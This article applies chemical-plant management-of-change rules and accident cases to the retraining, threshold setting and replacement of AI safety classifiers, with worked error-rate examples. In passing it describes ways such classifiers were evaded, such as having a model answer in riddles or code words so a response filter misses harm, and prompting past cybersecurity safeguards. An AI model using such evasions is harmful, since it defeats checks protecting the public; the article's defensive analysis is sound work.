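# Change control for retraining and threshold updates of safety classifiers

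## What is a safety classifier, and what counts as changing one?

A safety classifier is a learned model that scores content for a defined harm so that the system around it can block, flag or route that content. Social networks run these models on posts and uploads, and AI companies run them on users' chatbot prompts and the responses. The harms range from common ones, such as harassment, to rare ones, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. Operators often retrain a classifier, change the score at which the system acts, or switch to a cheaper design. Other fields have rules for altering a safeguard already in service. Chemical plant operators review modifications before making them, and the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, can approve specified future changes to an AI device in advance. How far such rules apply to safety classifiers depends on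 how a classifier works and what can change it.

### Input, score, threshold, action

Every safety classifier, however elaborate, takes an input, computes a score, compares the score with a threshold and triggers an action.

The input may be a single message, an image, a model's answer or a whole conversation. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers outside developers a free moderation service that accepts text and images. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic's help page for one of its Claude models, the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can set off the filter.

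OpenAI's service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen harm categories, and a higher score means more confidence that the content belongs in the category. The threshold is the lowest score that triggers the classifier's action. The service also returns a yes-or-no flag, but developers who want a stricter or laxer filter can set their own thresholds on the scores.

The action taken on a score is a separate choice. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, under which they may filter the content, send it to a human reviewer or act against the account. Some classifiers never block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes one in which Claude rates a conversation for safety right after answering, and the rating goes to offline review.

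A classifier makes two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through (one minus recall, also called sensitivity). Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (one minus specificity). Business Today reports that Anthropic's monitor on Claude Fable 5 finds 78% of the conversations that a heavier classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its miss rate is therefore 22% overall and 6% for high-priority conversations. These miss rates are measured against the heavier classifier's flags, so they don't count harmful conversations that both classifiers miss.

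Engineers in hazardous industries use the word "barrier" for anything meant to stop a hazard from causing harm or to limit that harm. A safety classifier is a barrier in this sense because it stands between a capable model and a person who would misuse it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) similarly describes classifiers as one imperfect layer in a "defense in depth" that also includes trained refusals and later analysis of misuse.

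### A worked example: one million messages a day

Suppose a service receives one million messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier's scores for each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless messages and 3 for harmful ones.

These scores run below 0 and above 1, unlike OpenAI's, but only the scale differs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe, a very small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations and then rescales the sum to between 0 and 1. The scores in the example are like the sum before rescaling. The example assumes normal distributions to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

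The miss rate is Φ(*t* − 3) and the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(*t*), where *t* is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard normal population below a value. At a threshold of 2, the miss rate is Φ(−1), or 15.9%, so the classifier misses about 16 of the 100 harmful messages. The false-alarm rate is 2.3%, which produces about 22,750 false alarms across 999,900 harmless messages. The classifier therefore raises about 22,800 flags a day, and only 84 of them, about one in 270, are for harmful messages.

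| Threshold | Miss rate | Harmful messages let through | False-alarm rate | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 7 | 6.7% | 66,800 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 16 | 2.3% | 22,750 |
| 2.5 | 30.9% | 31 | 0.6% | 6,200 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Raising it by half a point means the classifier flags over 16,000 fewer harmless messages a day but misses 15 more harmful ones. Reducing both errors requires a classifier that better separates harmful messages from harmless ones.

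The classifier in the example is weak by the standards of the leading laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for several of their classifiers at the score where the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of exchanges between people and chatbots. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% in the example would need a threshold of about 3.1, which would let through more than half of the harmful messages. A classifier that has to work at such a low rate needs a much wider gap between the scores of harmful and harmless messages.

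### A deployed system: the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company added the filter because it judged that the model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon.

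The classifier checks the user's request and anything else the model reads, and it also checks the model's output for harmful content. When it flags something, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological capability, and notifies the user of the switch. Anthropic describes the threshold as a boundary with a "safety margin", meaning that the classifier deliberately flags some requests that are very likely benign so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. At launch the margin was very wide. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a writer recounts asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" and being switched to the weaker model.

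In August Anthropic changed the classifier. Its staff rewrote the "constitution", the rules that separate safeguarded content from allowed content, and added detailed exemptions for benign uses. They took comments from experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data from the revised rules, and retrained and tested the classifier. In testing, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to the weaker model. The new version went live first on Anthropic's own apps and platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow, so for a time the version a customer used could depend on where they had bought access.

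In the worked example, an operator who made an 85% cut by raising the threshold alone would have to move it from 2 to about 2.7, and the miss rate would rise from 15.9% to about 38%. To make the same cut with no extra misses, the operator would need a classifier that widened the gap between the two groups of scores from 3 to about 3.7. Anthropic credits better separation, saying the classifier now distinguishes more finely between benign and dual-use queries (those that could serve either research or harm). The company gave a figure for the drop in fallbacks but none for harmful and dual-use research content, where it said only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger".

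### Seven kinds of change

Process safety calls for management of change, a documented review and authorisation, before anyone alters a barrier. To apply this to a safety classifier, an operator has to know which acts count as altering it, and there are seven.

1. Moving the threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic recalibrated the thresholds of an early system to reduce its false alarms, and expanded their techniques for augmenting the training data at the same time. The revised system refused an extra 0.38% of a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, which is about 19 of them.

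2. Retraining on new data. Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 past its cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026. Anthropic responded with a newly trained classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it also flags more harmless coding and debugging work.

3. Changing the architecture. The system of 2025 used one classifier for prompts and another for responses, and the response classifier read each answer on its own. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past it by having the model answer in riddles or code words that made no sense without the question. They replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This was sturdier but cost about 50% more to run, so they added a cheap first stage that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive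 second stage. In the final version a linear probe does the screening.

4. Redefining the harm or the labelling rules. Anthropic's rewritten biology constitution is an instance. After such a rewrite the same question may count as harmful one day and harmless the next, and the old and new miss rates no longer measure the same thing. The lines can be quite fine: under OpenAI's definitions, hateful content about chess players is harassment and does not count as hate, because chess players are not a protected group. Moving that line would alter the error rates for both categories even if nobody touched the model.

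5. Replacing the model that the classifier guards. When Opus 5 succeeded Opus 4.8, Anthropic set the safeguards "in line with those capability gains", in the words of Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A miss costs more when the model behind the filter can do more, even if the miss rate stays the same. For a linear probe the change goes deeper, since the probe reads the guarded model's activations and a new model supplies different ones. OpenAI faces the same dependence: OpenAI's *Path to Astra* mentions that the company added activation classifiers to its safeguards for GPT-5.6.

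6. Changing the action taken on a flag. Fable 5 at first gave quietly degraded answers to users who seemed to be developing rival language models. After a public outcry Anthropic switched within days to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. This kind of change need not move a single score, yet it can affect security. In the announcement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic explained that users can probe visible safeguards, which therefore have to be more robust.

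7. Exempting users or switching the filter off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the company's biology classifiers had been off for that many exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Exemptions can also be deliberate and narrow, as in Anthropic's programme that gives life scientists more permissive biology safeguards on some models. The miss rate on traffic that bypasses the filter is 100%. If 5% of the messages in the worked example bypassed it, and carried their share of the harm, the overall miss rate would rise from 15.9% to 20.1%.

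A single change can be of several of these kinds. The August update of the biology classifier redefined the harm and retrained the model in one release, so outsiders can't easily tell which of the two produced the 85%.

A supplier can also change a classifier that an operator relies on. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a moderation model built on GPT-4o that covered additional harms and had scores calibrated to reflect the likelihood of a match. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, and cautions that policies built on its scores "may need recalibration over time". An upgrade may therefore make a filter that blocks everything scoring above 0.8 stricter or laxer, even if the developer hasn't changed any code.

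### Why operators make them

One reason is drift, in which the messages people send change while the classifier stays the same. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) is dated June 2026, but its accuracy figures come from tests OpenAI ran when it released the model in September 2024, using the datasets available then. They don't measure how well the model handles the slang, news or evasions of 2026. To keep training data close to real use, OpenAI continually combines de-identified production data with expert labelling and synthetic examples.

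Developers have to change classifiers more quickly when new misuse appears, as happened after the Amazon report. The need to reduce computation is a steadier reason for change. The first constitutional classifiers added about 23% to the computation needed to run the guarded model, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the two-stage design adds about 1%.

Complaints about false alarms give an operator reason to loosen a classifier, while new misuse gives it reason to tighten one. Anthropic faced both pressures within nine weeks of Fable 5's launch. It tightened the cybersecurity classifier in June, which caused more false alarms, and loosened the biology classifier in August. False alarms are more likely to be reported because the people affected notice them. In the worked example, the senders of about 22,750 harmless messages a day have a reason to complain,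 while the senders of the 16 harmful messages that got through have every reason to keep quiet. An operator that relies only on user reports will therefore learn a lot about its false alarm rate and almost nothing about how often it misses harmful messages.

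## What does process safety require before a barrier is modified?

Chemical plants get the same lopsided feedback, because people complain about a needless shutdown that day but don't notice that a safety system can no longer act until the plant needs it. Process safety, the branch of engineering that deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases, therefore requires management of change before anyone modifies a safety system, rather than leaving the decision to whoever is under pressure to stop the complaints.

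In the United States this duty comes from a federal regulation, 29 CFR 1910.119, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1992. The current text, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers processes that involve listed chemicals above set quantities, or at least 10,000 pounds of certain flammable gases or liquids in one place. Paragraph (l) covers management of change. In the preamble to the rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), OSHA explained that many of the accidents it had reviewed resulted from some change to the process, and gave the explosion at Flixborough in England as its example.

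### Paragraph (l), step by step

The employer needs written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to any facility where the change affects a covered process. OSHA's July 1990 draft left out operating procedures, as did the minimum requirements that Congress enacted four months later. The company Air Products and Chemicals argued that a new way of running the plant deserves the same scrutiny as new piping, and OSHA agreed and added operating procedures.

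The one exemption is for a replacement in kind, defined as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". OSHA's draft did not define the phrase. Exxon proposed the definition that OSHA adopted almost word for word, and warned against taking the phrase to mean the same brand and model number. A pump from a different maker can therefore be a replacement in kind, while a valve that looks identical may not be. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, an appendix of advice to employers, gives the example of a maintenance department that swaps a steel valve for a brass one, a subtle change that still needs evaluation. If the specification omits a property that matters, a part without that property still qualifies. Whether a retrained classifier could ever qualify also depends on what its specification covers.

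For every other change, the employer must address five matters before making it. The table expands on OSHA's brief descriptions of these matters and applies them to an operator who wants to raise the threshold from 2 to 2.5 in the worked example of one million messages a day.

| Matter | In a chemical plant | For the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why the change should work, with calculations | Score distributions for harmful and harmless messages, measured on recent traffic |
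| Effect on safety and health | Which hazards it adds or makes worse | Harmful messages let through rise from 16 to 31 a day |
| Changes to operating procedures | New limits and instructions for staff | Human reviewers get about 6,300 flags a day, down from 22,800 |
| Time period | Permanent, or until a stated date | Permanent, or until a retrained version is ready |
| Authorisation | Who may approve it | Someone who answers for missed harm as well as for complaints |

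OSHA requires employers to address the five matters but lets them judge whether their answers are good enough, and no inspector sees the change in advance. The agency chose this approach deliberately. An earlier OSHA report, quoted during the rulemaking by the consulting group Organization Resources Counselors, had warned that detailed technical specifications "tend to freeze technology". This flexibility also means that an employer can address all five matters badly and still have a complete form.

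The depth of the review can vary with the change. OSHA suggests that a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough where the effect is minor and well understood. A complex or significant design change may call for a formal hazard evaluation, with approvals from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. This scheme works only if someone can tell minor changes from significant ones before the analysis. In all three accidents described below, the people on site mistook a dangerous change for a manageable one.

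After a change is approved and before the process starts up again, the employer must inform and train everyone whose work the change affects. Some companies wanted to limit this to the people who run the process, but OSHA extended it to maintenance and contract workers, because a worker who hasn't heard of a change may cause an accident by doing the job as before. The employer must also update the operating procedures and the "process safety information", a written record of the hazards, technology and equipment. It includes the safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure, the design basis of the relief systems, and safety systems such as interlocks, which stop an operation automatically when conditions become unsafe.

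Paragraph (i) requires a pre-startup safety review of new facilities, and of modified ones if the modification is significant enough to require a change in the process safety information. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the reviewers confirm that the construction and equipment match the design specifications, that adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place, that a modified facility has been through management of change, and that the operators have finished their training. The review checks that the plant was built as approved, after management of change has established whether the alteration is a good idea. In software, this review would catch an engineer who tested one version of a classifier and deployed another, or who entered the wrong threshold.

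### Setpoints, bypasses and IEC 61511

The closest physical counterpart to a safety classifier is a safety instrumented system. A sensor measures a quantity such as pressure, a controller compares the reading with a trip setpoint, and a valve or switch brings the process to a safe state when the reading crosses the setpoint. The setpoint corresponds to the classifier's threshold. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* lists many reasons engineers modify these systems, including new technology, quality requirements, equipment malfunctions and safety.

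IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. It divides a system's life into stages: hazard and risk assessment, allocation of safety functions, written safety requirements, design, installation and validation, operation and maintenance, and modification or decommissioning. Before modifying a system, its owner has to analyse how the change could affect functional safety, meaning the system's ability to do its protective job. If the analysis finds a possible effect, the engineers return to the earliest stage the change affects and work forward from there. They then re-test to show that the changed function works and that the functions they didn't intend to change are unaffected.

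Returning to an earlier stage matters most for setpoints. Suppose a vessel can safely hold 12 bar and its shutdown system trips at 10 bar. In the worst case, the pressure rises by 0.2 bar a second, the shutdown valve takes 5 seconds to close, and the sensor reads 0.3 bar too low. The pressure then peaks at 10 + (0.2 × 5) + 0.3 = 11.3 bar, leaving a margin of 0.7 bar. Operators tired of needless shutdowns ask to raise the setpoint to 11 bar. The worst-case peak would then be 12.3 bar, above the vessel's safe limit. Engineers would not discover this from a functional test, because the system would trip at 11 bar every time. They would discover it only by going back to the safety requirements and repeating the calculation that produced the original setpoint.

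An operator who changes a classifier's threshold has no equivalent calculation to repeat. The vessel's strength limits the setpoint, but every useful threshold lets some harm through, and the operator has to estimate how much from labelled examples that may no longer resemble the traffic. A threshold change therefore needs more fresh evidence than a setpoint change.

OSHA counts changes to alarms and interlocks, and revisions to computer programs, as equipment changes, though paragraph (l) doesn't mention setpoints. Under its guidance, plant operators may freely adjust pressure, temperature and flow within the established range, but need a written management-of-change review to go outside it. By this reasoning, a classifier's threshold is a limit, so changing it modifies the barrier, while variation in the scores of individual messages does not.

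Maintenance staff sometimes have to disable, or bypass, a trip while they test or repair it. IEC 61511 allows the process to keep running during a bypass only if other measures make up for the lost protection. Training material on OSHA's website lists both running a process with safety systems out of service and lengthening the interval between inspections as changes that need managing. OSHA first proposed requiring employers to correct any deficient equipment before using it again. Oil and chemical companies objected that stopping and restarting a plant is itself dangerous. The final rule lets employers make the repair later, "in a safe and timely manner", if they take the necessary steps to keep the process safe until then.

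A bypass is usually meant to be temporary, but temporary changes go through the same review as permanent ones. OSHA notes that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes. It advises employers to set and monitor a time limit, and to use the management-of-change procedure to confirm that the equipment is back in its original condition. Paragraph (l) also has no exemption for emergencies.

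### Flixborough, 1974

Nypro's works at Flixborough made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the report of the official inquiry, describes six reactors in series, each 14 inches lower than the one before. They held cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, at 155°C and a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm². On the evening of 27 March 1974 staff found the fifth reactor leaking, and by the next morning they had traced a crack about six feet long. At a meeting that day, they decided to remove the reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe.

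The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site measured 20 inches. Because the two reactors stood at different heights, the fitters made a dog-leg from three lengths of pipe and hung it between two bellows, which are flexible joints. Staff had calculated that a 20-inch pipe could carry the flow and that a straight one could take the pressure, but nobody did the calculation for a bent one. Pressure in a dog-leg pushes the two ends out of line, and it loaded the bellows with a thrust of about 38 tonnes and with sideways forces they were not designed to take. The maker's guide warned clearly against the arrangement. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The plant was running again by 4 am on 1 April, less than four days after the meeting.

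The pipe worked without trouble for two months, then failed on 1 June. The escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaging 1,821 houses.

Nobody asked what forces the pipe would bear at 11 kg/cm², the pressure at which the safety valves opened. A review of the technical basis would have raised that question. Before restarting, staff pressurised the assembly to only 9 kg/cm² and looked for leaks. The relevant British Standard called for a test that, by the court's reckoning, would have gone above 11 kg/cm², and the court thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the pipe and prevented the disaster. On the morning of the explosion, the pressure reached 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm² while the plant was warming up. The technician on duty saw no cause for alarm, and the court agreed with him, but the pressure was already higher than in the leak test.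 Re-testing a modified barrier under everyday conditions shows only how it performs under those conditions. In the same way, testing a safety classifier on ordinary traffic doesn't show whether it will hold up against people working hard to get round it.

Authorisation would also have been difficult, because the post of works engineer was vacant and no one on site had the mechanical engineering training to see the problem. Nypro had told its engineers that they could call on a senior engineer from the National Coal Board, a part-owner of the company, but nobody consulted him about the pipe. He told the court that he would have insisted on finding the cause of the crack and inspecting the other reactors before any restart. The court believed that the extra days would probably have been enough for someone to notice that the pipe was unsafe.

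The court cleared everyone of knowingly taking a risk. Those at the meeting regarded the connection as "a routine plumbing job", so a review that starts only when somebody recognises a hard problem would not have started at Flixborough. Paragraph (l) avoids this by making review the default and the exemption narrow. The 20-inch dog-leg had no design specification. Mundy (2024), in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, notes that few people in 1974 appreciated the concept of management of change. The court recommended something close to it, that companies should design, build, test and maintain a modification to the same standards as the original plant.

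Engineers have since disputed what set off the failure. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* recounts a theory that water mixed with the hot cyclohexane and vaporised, causing a sudden rise in pressure. Work commissioned by the British safety regulator in 2000 confirmed that such a mixture can cause a pressure surge. If the theory is right, the missing calculation mattered even more, because the reviewers would have needed to consider a surge as well as the steady load.

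The inquiry also found a barrier that a change of setting could disable. If the plant's stock of liquid nitrogen ran low, an automatic system would shut off the air supply and flush the reactors with nitrogen. A timer in the control room set the length of the flush, and setting it to zero overrode the system. The court blamed the explosion on the pipe, not the timer, but the case shows why a list of bypasses should include extreme settings. Similarly, a threshold of 1.1 disables a classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1, even though the system still reports that it is running.

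### Anacortes, 1998

*Management of Change*, an August 2001 bulletin from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes the next accident, which happened when the American rule had been in force for six years.

At the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, a delayed coker turned heavy oil into lighter products in drums several storeys high. Each drum filled with a hot, tarry mass, which workers cooled with steam and then water until it hardened into coke they could cut out. On 24 November 1998, a storm cut the power when one drum was about 7% full. Steam production didn't resume until ten hours after the power came back. By then the oil in the inlet pipe had begun to solidify, so the operators couldn't cool the drum in the usual way.

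The refinery had had a similar incident in 1996, when workers put water into a partly filled drum and a torrent of water, oil and coke poured out as they opened it. An internal team recommended written procedures for such drums, but nobody finished writing them. The supervisor in 1998 remembered the incident and told the night shift to add no water and let the drum stand. The next morning he met the operators to decide what to do, with no engineer present. The bottom flange felt cool, and sensors on the outside of the drum read about 230°F, compared with 800°F for a typical full drum. The group concluded that the contents had cooled enough, tried to inject some steam, and had the drum opened about 37 hours after the power failure. Hot vapour came out of the bottom and caught fire, killing the supervisor, an operator and four contract workers.

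The sensors worked, but they measured the temperature next to the wall, where the tar had cooled, while the tar in the middle stayed hot and kept breaking down into hot, pressurised oil. A review needed to ask how hot the middle of the drum was and how anyone knew. According to the CSB, a heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool, and a hazard analysis would probably have exposed the limits of the readings. A miss rate measured against another classifier's flags has a similar limit, because it leaves out anything both classifiers miss.

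The event at Anacortes didn't look like a change, because nobody had bought new equipment or rewritten a procedure, but the plant had entered a condition for which it had no procedure. CSB concluded that management of change has to cover abnormal situations and departures from standard conditions as well as planned alterations. It also concluded that this depends on well-defined limits, so that staff can tell when they have left the normal range. It passed on advice from an industry body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, to require a "variance" for such departures, a document that explains the departure, its reasons, its duration and the control measures, with approval from a level of management that suits the risk. For a classifier, the equivalent of the partly filled drum is drift, which no one would review under a change procedure that reacts only to new code.

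The bulletin's other case began with a planned change at CONDEA Vista, a detergent manufacturer in Baltimore. In 1998 the company stopped adding aluminium chloride to a reactor and began adding powdered aluminium, from which the catalyst formed inside the reactor. The powder was denser, and together with some early overfeeding it overloaded the mixer, which the company had not changed. Sludge settled and plugged the outlet. About three months after the switch, a chemist and an engineer tried to dissolve the sludge with water. They went home when the temperature seemed steady, unaware that the sensor was in a stagnant pipe. The day supervisor then left a one-line instruction to clear the plug with steam. He meant a short burst, but the night supervisor took it to mean continuous steam, and within minutes the reactor exploded, injuring four people. The duty to inform and train the people affected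 by a change is meant to prevent such misunderstandings. The unchanged mixer is also comparable to a classifier that stays the same when its operator replaces the model it guards.

### How well does the system work?

The CSB judged that better management of the change could have prevented both accidents in its bulletin, and noted that neither situation was an emergency, so staff had time to look more closely. These cases are good evidence that skipping the review is dangerous, but much weaker evidence of how often a review catches a problem, because investigators study accidents and seldom hear about changes that reviewers rejected.

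ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, relays OSHA's list of the areas where employers commonly break the management-of-change rules: changes to equipment design and operating procedures, regular maintenance and repair, and documenting time limits for temporary changes. The article promotes management-of-change software and gives no figures. Johnson, in *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’*, reports that OSHA stepped up its refinery inspections in 2007 and found many problems with how companies identified and corrected equipment deficiencies. These findings concern the upkeep of barriers more than changes to them, but an uncorrected fault in a safety device amounts to an unapproved bypass.

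The items on OSHA's list match the weak points in the rule. People rely on the replacement-in-kind exemption most often during maintenance, and the person holding the spare part usually decides whether it applies. That person has a job to finish and may never have seen the design specification. Without a time limit, a temporary change can gradually become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because there is no date by which someone must remove it. The temporary pipe at Flixborough was in its third month of use when it failed.

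Companies can also complete the paperwork without doing the analysis. Ulric Roy of Invensys, a supplier of industrial control systems, argues in Control Global's *Managing Change to Follow OSHA-PSM Standard* that management of change is a process, "not a form", and says that company programmes have matured very slowly, driven mostly by regulators. He had products to sell, but the Anacortes case supports his argument. The 1996 team there did the analysis and made the right recommendation, but the refinery had no way to ensure that anyone carried it out.

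OSHA addresses this kind of decay by requiring audits. Employers must certify at least every three years that they have evaluated their compliance, and must document how they corrected any deficiencies. They must also revalidate the hazard analysis of the whole process at least every five years, which gives them a chance to notice the combined effect of separately approved changes. Companies can also let audits lapse. After a fire at the oil company Tosco's Avon refinery, CSB found that the company had carried out no relevant documented safety audit in the preceding three years, and recommended periodic audits covering the management-of-change programme.

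To find unapproved changes, a plant auditor has to walk the site looking for pipes and valves that don't match the drawings. The operator of a classifier can find them more easily if its systems log every new model version, threshold and exemption with a time and a name. Comparing that log with the list of approvals would show how many changes were made without review, which the chemical industry's accident reports and inspections don't show.

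## Is a retrained classifier ever a like-for-like replacement?

Replacement in kind is the only exemption from management of change, so an operator in a hurry has a reason to claim it for a retrained classifier. But a retrained classifier can behave differently even if the engineers kept the architecture, took the new training data from the same source and left the threshold alone. Retraining can shift the scores relative to the threshold, and it can change which messages the classifier gets wrong without changing the number of errors.

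### Old threshold, new scores

In the earlier example of a service with one million messages a day, harmless messages score 0 on average, harmful ones score 3, and the threshold is 2. Suppose the engineers retrain the classifier on recent data. Harmless messages now average −0.5 and harmful ones 2.8, and the standard deviation is still 1. The new version separates the two groups better, because the gap between their averages has grown from 3 to 3.3. Both averages have also fallen, which can happen when the new training set has a larger share of harmless examples, because the model learns that harm is rarer.

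| Version | Threshold | Harmful messages let through | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 | 16 | 22,750 |
| Retrained | 2 | 21 | 6,200 |
| Retrained | 1.8 | 16 | 10,700 |
| Retrained | 1.5 | 10 | 22,750 |

If the threshold stays at 2, the miss rate becomes Φ(2 − 2.8), or 21.2%. The better classifier then lets through five more harmful messages a day than the old one, or about 1,900 more a year. A threshold of 1.8 would restore the old miss rate and still remove more than half of the false alarms. A threshold of 1.5 would bring the false-alarm rate back to 2.3% and cut the misses to about 10 a day. Choosing between these settings is as much a policy decision as an engineering one.

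The loss would be hard to see in the operator's usual measurements. Daily flags fall from about 22,800 to 6,300, and complaints fall with them. Staff find that one flag in 80 is correct, compared with one in 270 before, so precision more than triples. The only sign of the loss is that confirmed harmful messages drop from 84 to 79 a day, which a manager could easily attribute to chance or to fewer attempts. To see the extra misses, the operator has to run both versions on labelled harmful messages, or have people read a sample of the messages the filter let through.

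Companies that sell security software have the same problem. Berlin (2026), of Cisco AI Defense, writes in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* that attacks change quickly while harmless traffic stays fairly stable, so teams retrain constantly, and each retraining tends to change the scores and break whatever uses them. He proposes tying the published score to a false-alarm rate, so that 0.5 always means one harmless item in 1,000 would score that high or higher, and 0.7 means one in 10,000. For each release, a program sorts the new model's scores on harmless traffic, finds the raw score that corresponds to each rate, and builds a conversion table. Customers keep their thresholds even when the raw scores change. In the worked example, the raw threshold would shift automatically from 2 to 1.5.

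Berlin tested the method on a public set of credit-card transactions, fitting the conversion on 59,706 legitimate payments and checking it on 139,315 others. The measured false-alarm rate came within 2.3% of its target for targets from 10% down to 0.1%, and within 7.2% at 0.01%. He calibrated only one fraud detector, so the test doesn't show how steady the scores stay through a series of retrainings.

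The method uses only harmless traffic, so it keeps the false-alarm rate constant, but the miss rate can still change. Suppose a botched retraining left a gap of only 1 between harmless and harmful messages. The calibrated classifier would still flag 2.3% of harmless messages, but it would miss 84 of the 100 harmful ones. Berlin acknowledges this and assesses detection separately, by comparing candidate models at the same false-alarm rate.

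### What a score of 0.8 means

Calibration more often means matching scores to probabilities. If a classifier is calibrated in this sense, 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are harmful. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) defines as Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|. To compute it, a tester sorts the classifier's *N* decisions into bands by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band *b*, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of decisions *n*ᵦ in each band. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) points out that an overconfident filter can let harmful content through with a score that suggests certainty.

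A calibrated score depends on how common harm is in the data used to calibrate it. In the original version of the worked example, a raw score of 2 is about 4.5 times as likely for a harmful message as for a harmless one. If half of all messages were harmful, a message with that score would have an 82% chance of being harmful. On the actual service, where 100 messages in a million are harmful, the chance is about one in 2,200. Blocking only messages that are more likely harmful than not would require a raw threshold of about 4.6 on that service, which would let through 94 of the 100 harmful messages. So if engineers recalibrate a classifier on data with a different mix, a threshold of 0.8 can block many more or many fewer messages than before, even if the model still ranks them in the same order.

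High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration either. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared several guard models, which are language models trained to act as safety classifiers. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate, but their confidence was less reliable than LLaDA-Guard's. An operator who switched models based on accuracy alone could therefore find that the old threshold doesn't suit the new model.

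A confidence threshold tuned on one dataset can send far more cases to review on another. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a guard model that decided a case itself if its confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise passed it to a person or a stronger model. The researchers tuned the threshold on development data so that the guard would decide 80% of cases. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, a version trained without a special calibration step decided only 34% to 42%, so reviewers expecting a fifth of the cases would have received around three-fifths.

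Some replacement classifiers have a threshold that can barely be adjusted. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. When the researchers limited it to a false-alarm rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. An operator who replaced an ordinary classifier with this one would lose the ability to trade misses against false alarms, and a comparison at the default setting would not reveal the loss.

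### Equal averages, different mistakes

Resetting the threshold can correct a shift in the scores, but it doesn't restore the old version's decisions on particular messages. A regression is an item that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) made regressions a research problem in their own right, using image classifiers at Amazon.

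Training starts from random weights and can produce many different models with about the same average error. For example, two copies of ResNet-152, a large image classifier, differed only in their random starting weights. Both labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images and fix errors on another 5.2%, leaving accuracy unchanged.

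Yan and colleagues then imitated several kinds of update and counted the regressions as a share of all test images.

| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same small model (ResNet-18), trained again on the same data | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Larger model of the same family | 30.2% | 25.9% | 4.9% |
| Larger model of a different family | 30.2% | 22.9% | 4.0% |
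| Twice as many training images | 28.6% | 23.7% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 categories instead of 500 | 19.3% | 23.7% | 8.1% |

Every update caused regressions, even those that cut the error rate by several points. Starting from shared weights didn't prevent them, as two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network on a second dataset still had a regression rate of 7.8%. Adding categories, which resembles adding a new harm to the policy, caused the most regressions.

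The researchers reduced regressions but could not eliminate them. One method trained the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, with six times the weight on images the old model had labelled correctly. This cut regressions in the repeated-training case from 6.4% to 2.4%, but the error rate rose slightly, to 30.5%. Averaging 16 models both before and after the update cut regressions to 1.7%, but took 16 times as much computation.

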